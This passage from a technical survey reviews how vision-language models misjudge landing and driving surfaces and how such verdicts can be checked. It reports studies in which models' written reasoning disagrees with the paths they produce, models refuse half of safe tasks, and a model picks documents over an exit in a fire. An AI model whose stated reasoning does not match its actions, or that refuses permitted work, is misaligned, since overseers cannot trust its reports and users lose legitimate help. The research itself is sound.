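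No comparable series of real flights seems to exist for a VLM that chooses the landing surface. Drones with models of this kind on board did fly in late 2026, but the tests measured navigation. In *VLN on the Fly* (Tayar, Tommaselli and colleagues, 2026), an indoor drone searched for everyday objects from spoken-style instructions and reached the target in 13 of 15 flights. In *OpenFlyV2* (2026), a drone using a model that produces movements instead of text followed its instructions in 48% of 100 outdoor flights. Success meant passing the landmarks in the right order and stopping near the last one, so a flight could count as successful even if it ended above a surface unsafe for landing, such as a pond.

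## How judgements fail in unfamiliar scenes

Simulated cities and stored photographs contain only the hazards that their makers thought of or happened to record. A robot in regular use will eventually meet a surface unlike any of them. Engineers call such a scene "out of distribution", but it is hard to say which scenes are out of distribution for a vision-language model.

### What counts as unfamiliar

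"Unfamiliar" has a fairly clear meaning for a small terrain network because engineers can go through the training images. In *OT-Drive*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used off-road photographs labelled by weather, time of day and type of road. They counted a scene as unknown if no training image had the same combination of the three. A snowy gravel track at night would be unknown even if the network had trained on snow, gravel and darkness separately.

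Outsiders usually can't check whether a large VLM trained on similar scenes, because developers rarely publish the training data. That data may include billions of images, some of them from public test sets. Training on a similar image also doesn't guarantee that the model learned anything useful for judging whether a surface is safe. Even if it trained on a photograph of the same roof, the caption was probably about architecture or property prices, not landing a drone.

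A scene can be new in its appearance, its combination of objects or the consequences of acting in it. For example, frost and low sun might make solar panels on a roof look unlike almost any photograph of solar panels. On a clear day the panels look ordinary, but a drone about to land on them is an unusual combination. A model that correctly identifies both the panels and the drone may be unable to predict whether the glass will crack or the drone will slide off.

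A model trained on much of the web has probably seen most kinds of surface, so combinations and consequences are likely to cause more of its errors than appearance does. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It tested language models on text descriptions of small grid worlds containing rooms, doors, fires, floods and pressure plates. The software that runs these worlds can mark every answer automatically. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of questions about what was in view but on 25.3% of questions about what an action would cause.

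The 0.4% does not apply to photographs, which are harder to read than text. Some of the harder levels also contained notices that contradicted what the model had observed, so poor prediction may not explain all of the 25.3%. Still, a model that mispredicts a fire from a perfect description is unlikely to do better from a picture. The landing tests fit this pattern, since fog and rain barely affected GPT-5 but empty highways led it to make unsafe landings.

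### Telling the failures apart

If a robot drives onto unsafe ground, the outcome alone doesn't reveal which component failed. Engineers can usually find out if they log the candidate regions, the model's text and the planned path:

| What the logs show | What failed | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| The good surface is missing from the candidates, or bad ground is among them | Segmentation or depth estimation | False rejection, or false acceptance if the VLM misses the mistake |
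| The text describes a hazard that does not exist | The model invented a hazard | False rejection |
| The text leaves out a visible hazard | The model missed a hazard | False acceptance |
| The text names the hazard, but the path ignores it | The link between reasoning and motion | Unsafe motion after a correct judgement |
| The verdict changes when only a marker or the wording changes | The model relied on a cue | Either error |

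None of these covers cases where the image lacks the necessary information, such as the depth of murky water. A run can also fail in several of these ways at once.

### The right surface never reaches the model

A segmentation network learns whatever visual patterns separate drivable from undrivable ground in its training images, and some of these patterns hold only in certain places. If most flat areas in the training images are drivable, the network may learn to treat flat ground as drivable. It may then label a flat area beside a gravel road as drivable even though a car should not enter that area. Zhao and colleagues observed such mistakes on gravel and dirt roads.

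They compared four networks on ORFD, a dataset of about 12,000 off-road images. The score is the mean IoU, which averages the overlap for drivable ground and for everything else:

| Network | Known combinations | Unknown combinations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFF-Net | 92.3% | 68.4% | −23.8 |
| M2F2-Net | 91.3% | 69.0% | −22.3 |
| ROD | 93.7% | 88.8% | −4.9 |
| OT-Drive | 95.4% | 95.2% | −0.3 |

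An engineer who tested OFF-Net only on known combinations would not have expected its poor segmentation on unknown ones, because its results on the known ones were excellent. But the unknown images came from only two scenes, so the size of the drop may reflect those two places as much as unfamiliar conditions in general. On ORAD-3D, a larger dataset with 102 training scenes instead of 21, OFF-Net lost only 2.5 points, M2F2-Net 2.9 and OT-Drive 1.0, while ROD, which had performed fairly well on ORFD, lost 7.9.

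OFF-Net and M2F2-Net combine the camera image with surface normals, which give the direction each piece of ground faces, while ROD uses the image alone. In the examples Zhao and colleagues show, OFF-Net and M2F2-Net did well at night but struggled on snow, and ROD did the opposite. Adding a sensor therefore doesn't protect a network against every change in conditions.

OT-Drive makes two changes. The first is to identify the conditions separately. Three small classifiers estimate the weather, the time of day and the type of road, and the system multiplies their probabilities:

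P(scene) = P(weather) × P(time of day) × P(road type).

If the classifiers give snow 0.8, night 0.9 and gravel 0.7, the probability of a snowy gravel road at night is about 0.50, even if no training image showed one. The system stores a text description of every combination as numbers. It averages these descriptions, weighted by their probabilities, to get a reference point for drivable ground and another for undrivable ground in the current conditions.

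The second change is in how the system compares the image with these reference points. It uses optimal transport, a method for matching two sets at the lowest total cost. The cost of matching a patch of the image to a reference point is

cost = 1 − similarity.

OT-Drive matches all the patches together instead of one at a time, and the totals must agree with a first estimate of how much of the image is drivable. It does this once for the camera image and once for the surface normals, then averages the results.

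This helps with new combinations of known conditions, but the lists of weather, times and road types are fixed, so volcanic ash on a road would still have no description of its own.

A VLM cannot approve a surface that was never among the candidates. One safeguard that takes little extra compute would be to send the whole image as well and ask whether it contains a better surface than the candidates.

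### The model invents a hazard

*CapNav* (Su, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether 13 VLMs could plan routes through 45 scanned buildings. Each model received a video tour, a list of places in the building, and a description of the traveller, which was an adult without disabilities, a wheelchair user, a humanoid robot, a four-legged robot or a sweeping robot. The model had to decide whether the trip was possible and either give a route or explain what blocked it. People established the correct answers by steering a virtual body of the traveller's size through each 3D scan.

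The researchers then took 1,500 answers from ten model settings and compared them with the 3D scenes:

| Error | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The path joined places that do not connect, or had the wrong start or end | 659 | 44% |
| The model reported an obstacle that did not exist | 418 | 28% |
| The model overlooked a gap or space that was too small | 191 | 13% |
| The reasoning contradicted the description of the traveller | 10 | 1% |

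The 418 invented obstacles included closed doors and heavy clutter. Like the birds that GPT-5 imagined on a simulated roof, they would make a robot refuse a safe route.

Scores generally rose when the models received more frames from the video, especially for the Gemini models. But when Su and colleagues read the answers, they found that extra views led some models to report more nonexistent obstacles, apparently because they began to treat a conspicuous object that blocked nothing as a barrier. Taking more pictures of a roof may therefore make a drone more likely to reject it.

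Models also invent objects because the task presupposes them. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 language models household tasks along with a written list of the objects in a simulated home. With ordinary prompts, 1.0% of the objects that GPT-4o mentioned were not in the home. When the researchers replaced the list with one from an unrelated scene that had nothing the task required, the figure rose to 36.8%. The models should have said the task was impossible, but they usually produced a plan anyway.

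These models invented objects they needed, not hazards. The equivalent error in a landing system would be reporting a clear patch of roof that does not exist, which is a false acceptance. The danger is greatest if the prompt requires the model to choose a site, as it did in the simulated city.

A model can also fail without inventing objects. In one example from Chakraborty and colleagues, a model told to turn on a washing machine that wasn't there turned on the shower instead. Every object in that plan was real, so a check for hallucinated objects would have passed it.

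When the researchers told Llama-3-8B which objects it had invented and asked for a revision, the share of invented objects in the impossible tasks fell from 38.5% to 17.2%. A second source of information also helped somewhat. In a small test with Qwen-VL-7B, the researchers added the name of an absent object to the task. The model included that object in its plan 31.8% of the time with only an image of the scene, 30.3% with only a text description and 24.4% with both. A landing system might likewise send the VLM a detector's list of objects along with the photograph.

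### The model misses a hazard

In the CapNav benchmark, narrow passages or a lack of turning room affected about 20% of the tasks. If the 1,500 sampled answers had the same mix, about 300 involved such a constraint, and the models overlooked it in roughly two-thirds of those. The models invented obstacles more than twice as often as they overlooked a lack of space, but this doesn't necessarily mean that VLMs are mostly too cautious, because they can invent an obstacle in any building.

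The models did much better with stairs and door sills than with narrow doorways. Stairs have a distinctive look, while a doorway that is five centimetres too narrow for a robot looks like any other doorway. The humanoid robot in the benchmark needed 0.9 metres of clearance and could not climb stairs. The models averaged 39% for this robot and 58% for an adult who could go anywhere. Even if the doorways and robots were both familiar, the models had to compare their sizes.

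Two remedies had mixed results. Extended reasoning raised the models' scores by an average of 6.9 points but increased the average response time from 15 to 124 seconds, which is far too slow for most robots. Su and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on a version of the benchmark expanded to 13,000 tasks. Its score rose from 45% to 55%, and its answers mentioned dimensions more often. But it also began to classify passable narrow routes as blocked, so the training replaced some false acceptances with false rejections. A depth sensor can measure a gap directly, so there is little reason to use a VLM for that.

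Sensors help less with hazards that have not developed yet. A bus may hide a pedestrian who is about to step out, or the road between two cars may be empty. In *BD-HazardVLM*, Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026) call these latent hazards. They assembled 500 photographs of roads in Bangladesh, where rickshaws, buses, market stalls and pedestrians often share space. They asked three small open models whether each scene contained a hazard, what the main one was, whether it was immediate or latent, and how severe it was.

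The models were 88.0% to 89.2% accurate at detecting whether a photograph contained a hazard. But 89% of the photographs did, so a program that always answered "yes" would have done about as well.

They did much worse at identifying the main hazard, with accuracies between 27.6% and 38.2%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best of the three, chose rickshaws and similar vehicles for 426 of the 500 photographs, although they were the main hazard in only 205. At least 221 of those answers were therefore wrong, which is three-quarters of the photographs where the main hazard was something else. Rickshaws are easy to spot, and the model apparently chose them even when a pedestrian or a damaged road was the greater danger.

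Accuracy on timing ranged from 1.6% to 12.4%, whereas always answering "latent" would have scored 80.8%. This gap suggests that the models and the annotators interpreted the categories differently. MiniCPM-V-4.6, for example, labelled every hazard either "immediate" or "both", and no photograph had "both" as its correct label. Treating a future danger as an immediate one is also a cautious mistake, so these scores are weak evidence that the models would overlook latent hazards in practice.

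The severity ratings are more worrying. InternVL3-8B had the best overall accuracy, 61.2%, but gave none of the 58 most severe cases a high rating. Qwen gave about three of them a high rating, and MiniCPM about 13. Overall accuracy can hide failures on the worst hazards, so anyone who tests a landing system should report results for those hazards separately.

It is unclear how much of this is due to unfamiliar roads, because Al Maruf and colleagues did not run the models on comparable photographs from Europe or North America. Small models might do just as badly there. Each photograph also had only one initial annotator, and judgements of severity are subjective. To isolate the effect of place, researchers would need matched photographs of similar hazards in different countries.

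### The plan ignores a hazard that the model named

Some driving systems use a vision-language-action model, which extends a VLM so that it also produces movements. Many of these models write out their reasoning first and then generate a path. It is natural to assume that the reasoning determines the path, but the usual design does not require this:

P(reasoning and path | image) = P(reasoning | image) × P(path | reasoning, image).

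The image appears in the last term, so the model can derive the path from the image without using the text. Training may encourage this, because developers typically reward paths that stay close to what a human driver did, and this reward does not penalize reasoning that has no effect on the path.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tested how well the two agree when something unusual happens. They took 66 scenes from driving in Germany and had Gemini 3.1 Pro edit a hazard into each, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle coming the wrong way or a falling cyclist. Gemini then judged whether the reasoning responded to the hazard, whether the path did, and whether both did so consistently. The researchers compared Alpamayo-1.5, an openly available driving model, with three versions of their own:

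| Model | Reasoning responded | Path responded | Both, consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |
| Trained on path accuracy | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained to match expert reasoning | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained for consistency | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |

In the scene with the cyclist, Alpamayo's written plan was to yield, but its path steered without slowing down. The written plan from the version trained on path accuracy was to slow down, but its path sped up. Anyone who read only the written plans would have approved both.

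Alpamayo's reasoning and path both responded to the hazard in 4.6% of scenes, which is about three scenes in the whole test. If the two had been completely unrelated, both would still have responded in about 2.6% of scenes by chance, so there is little sign here that one guided the other. The most common problem was that the model missed the hazard altogether, rather than a mismatch between the two. Neither the reasoning nor the path responded in at least two-thirds of the scenes.

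To train for consistency, Foutter and colleagues built a critic called Pinocchio from a small VLM. It checks five links: between the image and the description of the scene, the description and the justification, the justification and the chosen manoeuvre, the manoeuvre and the path, and the justification and the path. Leaving out a term for correct formatting, the reward is

reward = −(path error) + sum over the five links of log(probability that the link is consistent).

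The model's penalty is 0.1 for a link that the critic scores as 90% likely to be consistent, and 2.3 for one scored as 10% likely. On ordinary driving scenes from Germany, training with this penalty raised the share of fully consistent answers to 61%, from 43% with training on path accuracy alone. The path error grew by about 4%.

On the edited scenes, however, the improvement is five consistent responses instead of three, which is too few to show that consistency makes a car safer. The models had not trained on AI-generated images, and Gemini both made the edits and judged the results, so the absolute percentages may not apply to real fires and cyclists. Foutter and colleagues describe the test as an indication of direction, not a measure of driving ability.

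Most of the systems that judge surfaces avoid this problem by giving the planner only the verdict, which the planner can't work around. They can still lose information, as happened with GPT-5's warning about traffic on the highway. Engineers should check in either design that changing the stated hazard changes the motion.

### The verdict follows a cue instead of the scene

A model can also give the right verdict for a bad reason. Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem (2026) studied this in *SAVeS*, using household tasks where the same instruction is safe in one picture and dangerous in another. For example, putting the items on a counter into a jar is harmless if they are sweets, but dangerous if they are laundry pods and the jar is labelled for children. The researchers drew coloured circles on the pictures without changing the hazard, and told the model to look at the circles.

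These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on 67 pairs of pictures from an earlier benchmark:

| Picture | Refused the dangerous task | Identified the real hazard | Refused the safe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No circles, ordinary safety prompt | 34.3% | 10.4% | 14.9% |
| White circles | 41.8% | 19.4% | 14.9% |
| Red circles | 73.1% | 28.4% | 38.8% |

Changing the circles from white to red raised refusals of dangerous tasks by 31 points and refusals of safe tasks by 24 points. The model identified the real hazard only 9 points more often, so red evidently made it more likely to refuse in general but only slightly better at recognizing hazards.

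The refusal rate for dangerous tasks also depended on the prompt's wording. With the same red circles, it fell from 73.1% to 46.3% when the prompt mentioned circles without naming their colour.

The effect varied between larger models. On the same pictures, circles and an instruction to focus on them raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals of dangerous tasks from 26.9% to 61.2%. But it identified the real hazard barely more often, and its refusals of safe tasks rose from 20.9% to 49.3%. With the circles, Gemini 3 Flash identified the real hazard in 76.1% of cases, up from 47.8%, and refused slightly fewer safe tasks.

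When Qwen3-VL-8B received a close-up of the relevant object beside the full picture, with no markers on either, it identified the real hazard 35.8% of the time, more often than with red circles. Its refusal rate for safe tasks rose only to 20.9%.

Hinojosa and colleagues also made 60 new pairs of pictures with clearer hazards. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash both refused 98.3% of the dangerous tasks, but they also refused 50.0% and 56.7% of the safe ones, respectively. A drone that rejected half of all good roofs would often run out of battery. The exact rates are unlikely to apply to landing, because the pictures show kitchens and living rooms rather than terrain, and GPT-5 graded the answers. Still, the test shows why a study that includes only dangerous scenes can make an overcautious model look excellent.

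When a system prints numbers or coloured masks on an image before sending it to a VLM, the colour of a mask may affect the verdict even though the engineer chose it only for legibility. A simple test is to change the colours and the order of the numbers and see whether the model still accepts the same surfaces. Signs placed in a scene can also mislead landing decisions.

Ordinary rewording of the prompt seems less of a concern. In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models that control simulated robot arms and found that changes to a scene's layout or appearance reduced safety much more than ordinary changes to the instruction. This agrees with the tests of ROAM's prompt. Engineers with limited time should probably spend more of it varying the scenes than rephrasing the prompt.

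### Where large models cope better

Despite these failures, VLMs may still be better in unfamiliar places than the systems they would replace. Earlier terrain classifiers fail there too, and the larger models mostly did better in the comparisons of numbered masks with a trail-finding network and of ROAM with a fixed list of terrain types.

OT-Drive provides indirect evidence of the same kind. It is a trained segmentation network, not a VLM that gives verdicts, but it borrows an image encoder and a text encoder from a model trained on pictures and captions. Zhao and colleagues tested the system with parts removed. With neither the text descriptions of scenes nor the optimal transport step, its score on ORFD fell from 92.1% on known combinations to 73.1% on unknown ones. Adding only the text descriptions raised the scores to 94.4% and 94.1%. If the stripped-down version kept the same image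 encoder, as seems likely, broad visual training was not enough, and most of the robustness came from the text descriptions.

OT-Drive also kept its advantage on a different dataset. When the researchers trained the networks on ORFD and tested them on unknown combinations in ORAD-3D, OT-Drive scored 89.8% and the next best network scored 75.8%. However, these images came from only four scenes.

People also find some of these tasks hard. Su and colleagues gave four people 20 CapNav tasks each, with the same videos and instructions as the models. They averaged 60.6%, below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 67.2%, although the best person reached 74.8%. Some of the models' many errors must therefore come from the difficulty of reconstructing a building from a video.

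Newer models often make fewer mistakes, especially about what is in view. In the grid worlds of Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 10.0% of questions about what was in view incorrectly, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. The error rate for predicting consequences fell much less, from 29.0% to 25.3%.

In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked models to draw a safe path across maps made of text symbols. On the two harder maps, GPT-5 succeeded in all 100 attempts and GPT-4o in none. On another map with cells marked as unknown, GPT-5 always assumed that it could not cross them, which is a good default for a robot. In tests with photographs, GPT-5 picked the missing frame in a sequence from two options 92% of the time, while GPT-4o, at 54%, was close to guessing. But GPT-5 correctly identified which way the camera had turned only 64% of the time.

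The exceptions are serious enough that nobody should assume an upgrade is safer. Han and colleagues described a building on fire, mentioned important documents elsewhere as a distraction, and asked which way to go. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the exit in all 100 runs. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the exit in 67 and the documents in 32. Each model received the same prompt 100 times, so the result shows a specific weakness rather than a general decline.

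Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar reversal in tasks that were impossible in the simulated home. The share of mentioned objects that did not exist was 6.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 36.0% for the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Turning off the newer model's extended reasoning lowered its share to 18.4%. Both models are well behind the best of December 2026, but a builder who replaces one model with another should still rerun every scene that the old one judged correctly, because a higher average score can hide new failures.

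## Checking a verdict before acting on it

Before landing on a roof that a VLM has approved, a drone can usually check the verdict by looking again from closer up, querying another model, reading another sensor, consulting a map or asking a person. Each check takes time and is less useful the more often it repeats the mistakes of the first look.

Suppose each of two looks at a surface misses 10% of hazards. If the misses are independent, both looks miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of hazards. But if the second look repeats 60% of the first one's misses, both miss 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. The second look then catches only 40% of the hazards the first one missed, instead of 90%.

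A drone that lands only when both looks rate a roof as safe will also reject more safe roofs. If each look wrongly rejects 10% of safe roofs, two independent looks together reject 19%. If 60% of each look's wrong rejections are shared with the other, they reject 14%. A second look that shares the first one's errors is therefore a weaker safeguard, but it also leads the drone to reject fewer safe roofs.

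An engineer can measure how often the second check repeats the first one's misses by running both on labelled pictures of hazards. Ortiz and colleagues tested the ranking and confirmation stages of their simulated drone separately, so their scores do not show how often both stages miss the same hazard.

### The same model from closer up

Drone researchers used close-up checks before they had VLMs. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, built one with a segmentation network and pictures taken from about 50 metres up. The network takes about a minute to process a full 4K image, so it first processes a copy shrunk to 1,024 by 576 pixels. Software finds spots with no road, car or building nearby and ranks them. The network then processes the best spot again at full resolution. If the sharper picture shows something unsafe, the system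 moves on to the next spot. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) describes saving time in a similar way, by running a slow uncertainty check only on small parts of the image.

The close-up restores detail that shrinking the image removed, so it can correct mistakes caused by blur, but not those the network makes at every resolution.

Guerin and colleagues therefore added a check on the network's uncertainty. They run it several times on the same patch with random parts switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, and compute for each category

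score = average probability + 3 × standard deviation.

If "road" averages 5% with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, its score is 23%. With a cut-off of 20%, the system would treat a road as a real possibility and reject the spot.

Uncertainty matters only when the possible categories differ in safety. If the network finds that a spot could be either a tree or a person, the system still accepts it, because the drone comes down under a parachute and the designers count both as safe, but it rejects a spot that could be either a tree or a road. A VLM system could use the same idea with different categories. If two looks at a roof give different materials, such as gravel and concrete, the difference may not matter, but it does matter if one look gives a roof and the other a car park.

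If every spot fails, the drone cuts its motors and opens the parachute where it is. On 70 pictures from new places, some with simulated camera faults or bad weather, Guerin and colleagues found their system much safer than opening the parachute straight away. But the system never lands on buildings, so the test gives little evidence about choosing between roofs.

### A different model

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, compared 17 VLMs from eight families on three sets of questions about pictures. Their errors overlapped so much that the 17 models were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. Models from the same family tended to fail together. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, the majority was wrong although the best model was right. Letting each family agree on an answer before the families voted raised accuracy on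 those questions by 18 to 26 percentage points.

Choosing better models may not stop them from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. One language model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Voting can even be less accurate than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a text-only test of 15 models, the majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models was right.

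Instead of following the majority, a landing system could let any one model veto a site, so that a hazard gets through only if every model misses it. In the law test, the 15 models were all wrong on the same question only 1.6% of the time. But each extra model also adds false rejections, and a drone that needs 15 approvals might never land. Two or three models from different families may be a reasonable compromise, though none of these studies tested surfaces.

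Disagreement between models is also a useful warning. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a committee of VLMs that marks hallucinated passages in other models' answers. The committee ranked first in three of the four languages in a competition, and its members tended to disagree where human annotators did. Several trained models with a narrow task can evidently make a good checker. If they disagree about whether a roof is safe, that is a reason for the drone to look again, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that the roof is safe.

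### Evidence from outside the picture

Models that receive the same picture can also fail for the same reason. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three independently trained VLMs gave the same wrong answer with high confidence and made little use of the image. Another sensor is more likely than another VLM to catch such an error, especially when the camera cannot record the hazard at all.

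Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a safety system on a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The robot had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With only a colour camera, the system failed 85% of the time. With a thermal camera as well, it succeeded in all 20 trials. The system used a learned model of the scene, not a VLM, but a VLM could not read the temperature from a colour image either if the image does not reveal it.

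The researchers also estimated how much each sensor reveals about safety:

share of uncertainty removed = 1 − (uncertainty with the sensor / uncertainty without it).

The colour camera removed about 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, and the thermal camera removed about 80%. A simple classifier using only colour was right 87% of the time, because the wax was usually below the temperature limit. When the researchers gave safe and unsafe cases equal weight, its accuracy was only 63%. An engineer choosing a second sensor should therefore test it on the hazards that the camera misses. A thermal camera may help find people in the dark, but neither it nor lidar is likely to show whether a skylight can hold a drone's weight.

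Maps and cameras fail in different ways. Maps go out of date, but fog and strange textures don't affect them. In Hua and colleagues' study, map data prevented many of the worst ranking errors.

A person can add knowledge that neither the model nor the map has. *Do You Know the Way?* (2025) describes a robot system that asks someone to label images when it needs help and learns from the labels during deployment. This suits a ground robot that can stop and wait, but a drone with two minutes of battery left may not get an answer in time. A person who sees only the photograph is also limited by what it shows, as the widely varying ratings in the puddle study suggest.

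### The model's own confidence

These checks would use fewer resources if the system ran them only when the model was likely to be wrong. The simplest approach is to prompt the model for a confidence score. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested this on 100 food photographs, each with four possible answers, and degraded the images in six ways. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, gave an average confidence between 87% and 90% under every condition. In severe darkness its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its average stated confidence was still 87%.

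Larger reasoning models can have a related problem. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, found that the confidence VLMs state depends too little on their reasoning. A model may write that it should recheck something, reach a wrong answer and still report high confidence. Training a model to state better-calibrated confidence can make this worse, and the usual calibration scores do not detect it. *VL-Calibration* (2026) proposes training a model to report its confidence in what it sees separately from its confidence in its reasoning. This would be useful for landing because a drone can fly closer if the picture is unclear, but a closer look won't help if the uncertainty is about whether solar panels can hold the drone's weight.

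An alternative is to calculate confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to the words and word fragments in its answer as it generates them. Ferdous averaged these probabilities for each answer and measured how well the average separated right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the average probability scored above 0.9 in most conditions, while the model's stated confidence often scored close to 0.5.

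Some of these scores rest on very few mistakes. The model was 99% accurate on 100 clean photographs, so its 0.92 score there depends on a single wrong answer. The comparison under strong glare is more informative because it includes 13 wrong answers. Internal probability scored 0.91 and stated confidence scored 0.69. In severe darkness, where 78 answers were wrong, the score for internal probability fell to 0.62, and the data could not rule out that it was no better than guessing. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before sending an image to the model. A drone could do this simply by measuring the brightness and sharpness of the crop.

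Engineers can also check whether repeated answers agree, but this check, like ZeST's averaging, misses errors the model makes every time. In the landing study, InternVL 2.5 always preferred the correct roof at one crop size and the wrong one at another. Varying the crop between queries would have exposed this problem, but repeating the same query would not.

Another possibility is that the model contains a correct judgement that it doesn't express. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (October 2026), Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues traced how three open VLMs arrive at a safety verdict. They made 60 pairs of pictures in which a small change reverses the correct answer to a question such as "Can I swim here now?" They also made 57 pairs in which the picture stays the same and one word of the question changes.

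The researchers copied part of the model's internal state from the safe case into the unsafe one and measured how far the verdict moved:

recovery = (P after copying − P unsafe) / (P safe − P unsafe),

where P is the probability the model gives to "safe". If P is 0.9 for the safe picture, 0.1 for the unsafe one and 0.5 after copying, the recovery is 0.5. In the early layers of the network, copying the state for the changed part of the picture moved the verdict. In later layers, only copying the state at the end of the input had a large effect. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the change came at about layer 44 of 64.

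They then built a readout from the average difference between safe and unsafe cases in this final state. It predicted the model's answers with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.995 at the layer where the change occurred, but its AUROC against the correct labels levelled off at 0.75 to 0.82. When the model was about to call an unsafe scene safe, the readout usually indicated "safe" too.

A monitor built this way would mostly repeat the model's verdict. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues note that a correct judgement might exist elsewhere in the network, but their method did not find one. The pictures were also difficult for the models. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B each judged both pictures correctly in 25 of the 60 pairs, and InternVL3-8B did so in 15, the average expected from random guessing.

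### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

A system that uses confidence scores or safety ratings still needs a threshold. Conformal prediction sets one from examples with known answers, and it doesn't require the ratings to be accurate probabilities. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, give the rule for n examples and an allowed error rate α:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up;

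threshold = the k-th smallest score among the n examples.

To limit false acceptances, an engineer could apply it as follows:

1. Collect 50 pictures of unsafe surfaces like those the drone will meet.
2. Have the VLM rate the safety of each from 0 to 1, and sort the ratings from lowest to highest.
3. For a 10% error rate, compute 51 × 0.9 = 45.9 and round up to 46.
4. Use the 46th smallest rating as the threshold, and accept only surfaces with a higher rating.

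Suppose the 46th rating is 0.62. When the drone rates another unsafe surface, there are 51 ratings in all. If the new rating is equally likely to have any rank among them, it has at least a 46 in 51 chance of being among the lowest 46, so the chance that the drone accepts the surface is at most 5 in 51, or 9.8%.

This works even if the VLM is bad at the task, but the drone then rejects many safe surfaces. If the ratings were random, the threshold would let through about 10% of the unsafe surfaces and about 10% of the safe ones. A 10% error rate requires at least nine examples, and a 1% rate requires at least 99. With fewer, k is larger than n, and the drone can guarantee the error rate only by rejecting every surface.

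The 10% is also an average over the sets of 50 pictures the engineer might have collected. With continuous ratings, about 15% of such sets would give a threshold with a true error rate above 14%. A stricter threshold can guard against an unlucky set. *CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that searches buildings for objects. It uses 500 calibration runs and a correction that makes its guarantee hold with 99% confidence.

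The guarantee's scope depends on what the engineer calibrates. Like PIVOT, CPNAV starts with geometry. It uses depth measurements to find paths without obstacles, and GPT-5 Nano then rates how promising each one is. CPNAV's threshold limits how often the robot discards the right route to the object, but not how often a dangerous path gets a high rating. CPNAV also treats ground as passable if its height varies by less than 5 centimetres, so a still pond could pass the geometric test.

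The permitted error rates were also high, at 30% in simulation and 45% on the real robot. CPNAV had a higher success rate than a version without calibration, with relative gains of 6.2% and 12.4% on two sets of simulated buildings. In 24 runs on the real robot, the gain was 24.9%. Success here meant finding objects, so these gains don't show that the robot avoided more hazards.

### Why a new place breaks the guarantee

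Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. A new roof from the same city, season and camera might satisfy this. If the engineer calibrated on dry roofs and the drone meets an icy one, the new rating is no longer equally likely to have any rank. Ice might get higher ratings than every hazard in the calibration set, and the drone would accept it every time.

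Fifty frames from one approach to one roof don't count as 50 examples, because they mostly repeat the same information. Feliren and colleagues faced the same problem with networks that follow written directions through buildings. Each step affects what the robot sees next, so they calibrate on only the worst score from each complete route. When the calibration and test routes came from the same pool of buildings, the share of routes on which the method kept the right action at every step was on average within 0.2 percentage points of the target. When they calibrated in familiar buildings and tested in new ones, five of the six combinations of network and dataset fell short of the target.

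They also measured the average share of steps at which the method kept the right action, which is an easier standard to meet. Their method reached a 90% target on this measure even in the new buildings, but it often kept a long list of actions. On one dataset it kept an average of between 3.6 and 6.7 actions per step. A robot can't choose a direction from a list that long, but it can use the list's length to decide when to ask for help.

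In simulation, one network reached its destination in 71.2% of runs without help. Asking for help at 6.4% of steps raised this to 76.9%, and asking at 32.3% raised it to 91.1%. The simulated helper knew the whole building and never made a mistake, so the gains would be smaller with a real person. The researchers varied the rule for asking on the test routes, so anyone building such a system would need fresh data to choose a setting for that rule.

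Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, handle another kind of dependence. After calibration, a robot may take different paths and see obstacles from angles that the calibration pictures did not include. Their system draws boxes around obstacles and enlarges each box by a safety margin. For each calibration room, they find

score of the room = smallest margin that covers every obstacle from every sampled position.

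They then apply the conformal rule to the scores of about 400 rooms. Since each score reflects the worst position in the room, the guarantee holds whichever path the robot takes. In 100 new simulated rooms, the rate of missed obstacles stayed within the limit at every setting, while a version that averaged over positions exceeded it every time. In tests with a four-legged robot in 30 arrangements of chairs, the method made navigation up to 40% safer than the alternatives, but the robot completed somewhat fewer tasks.

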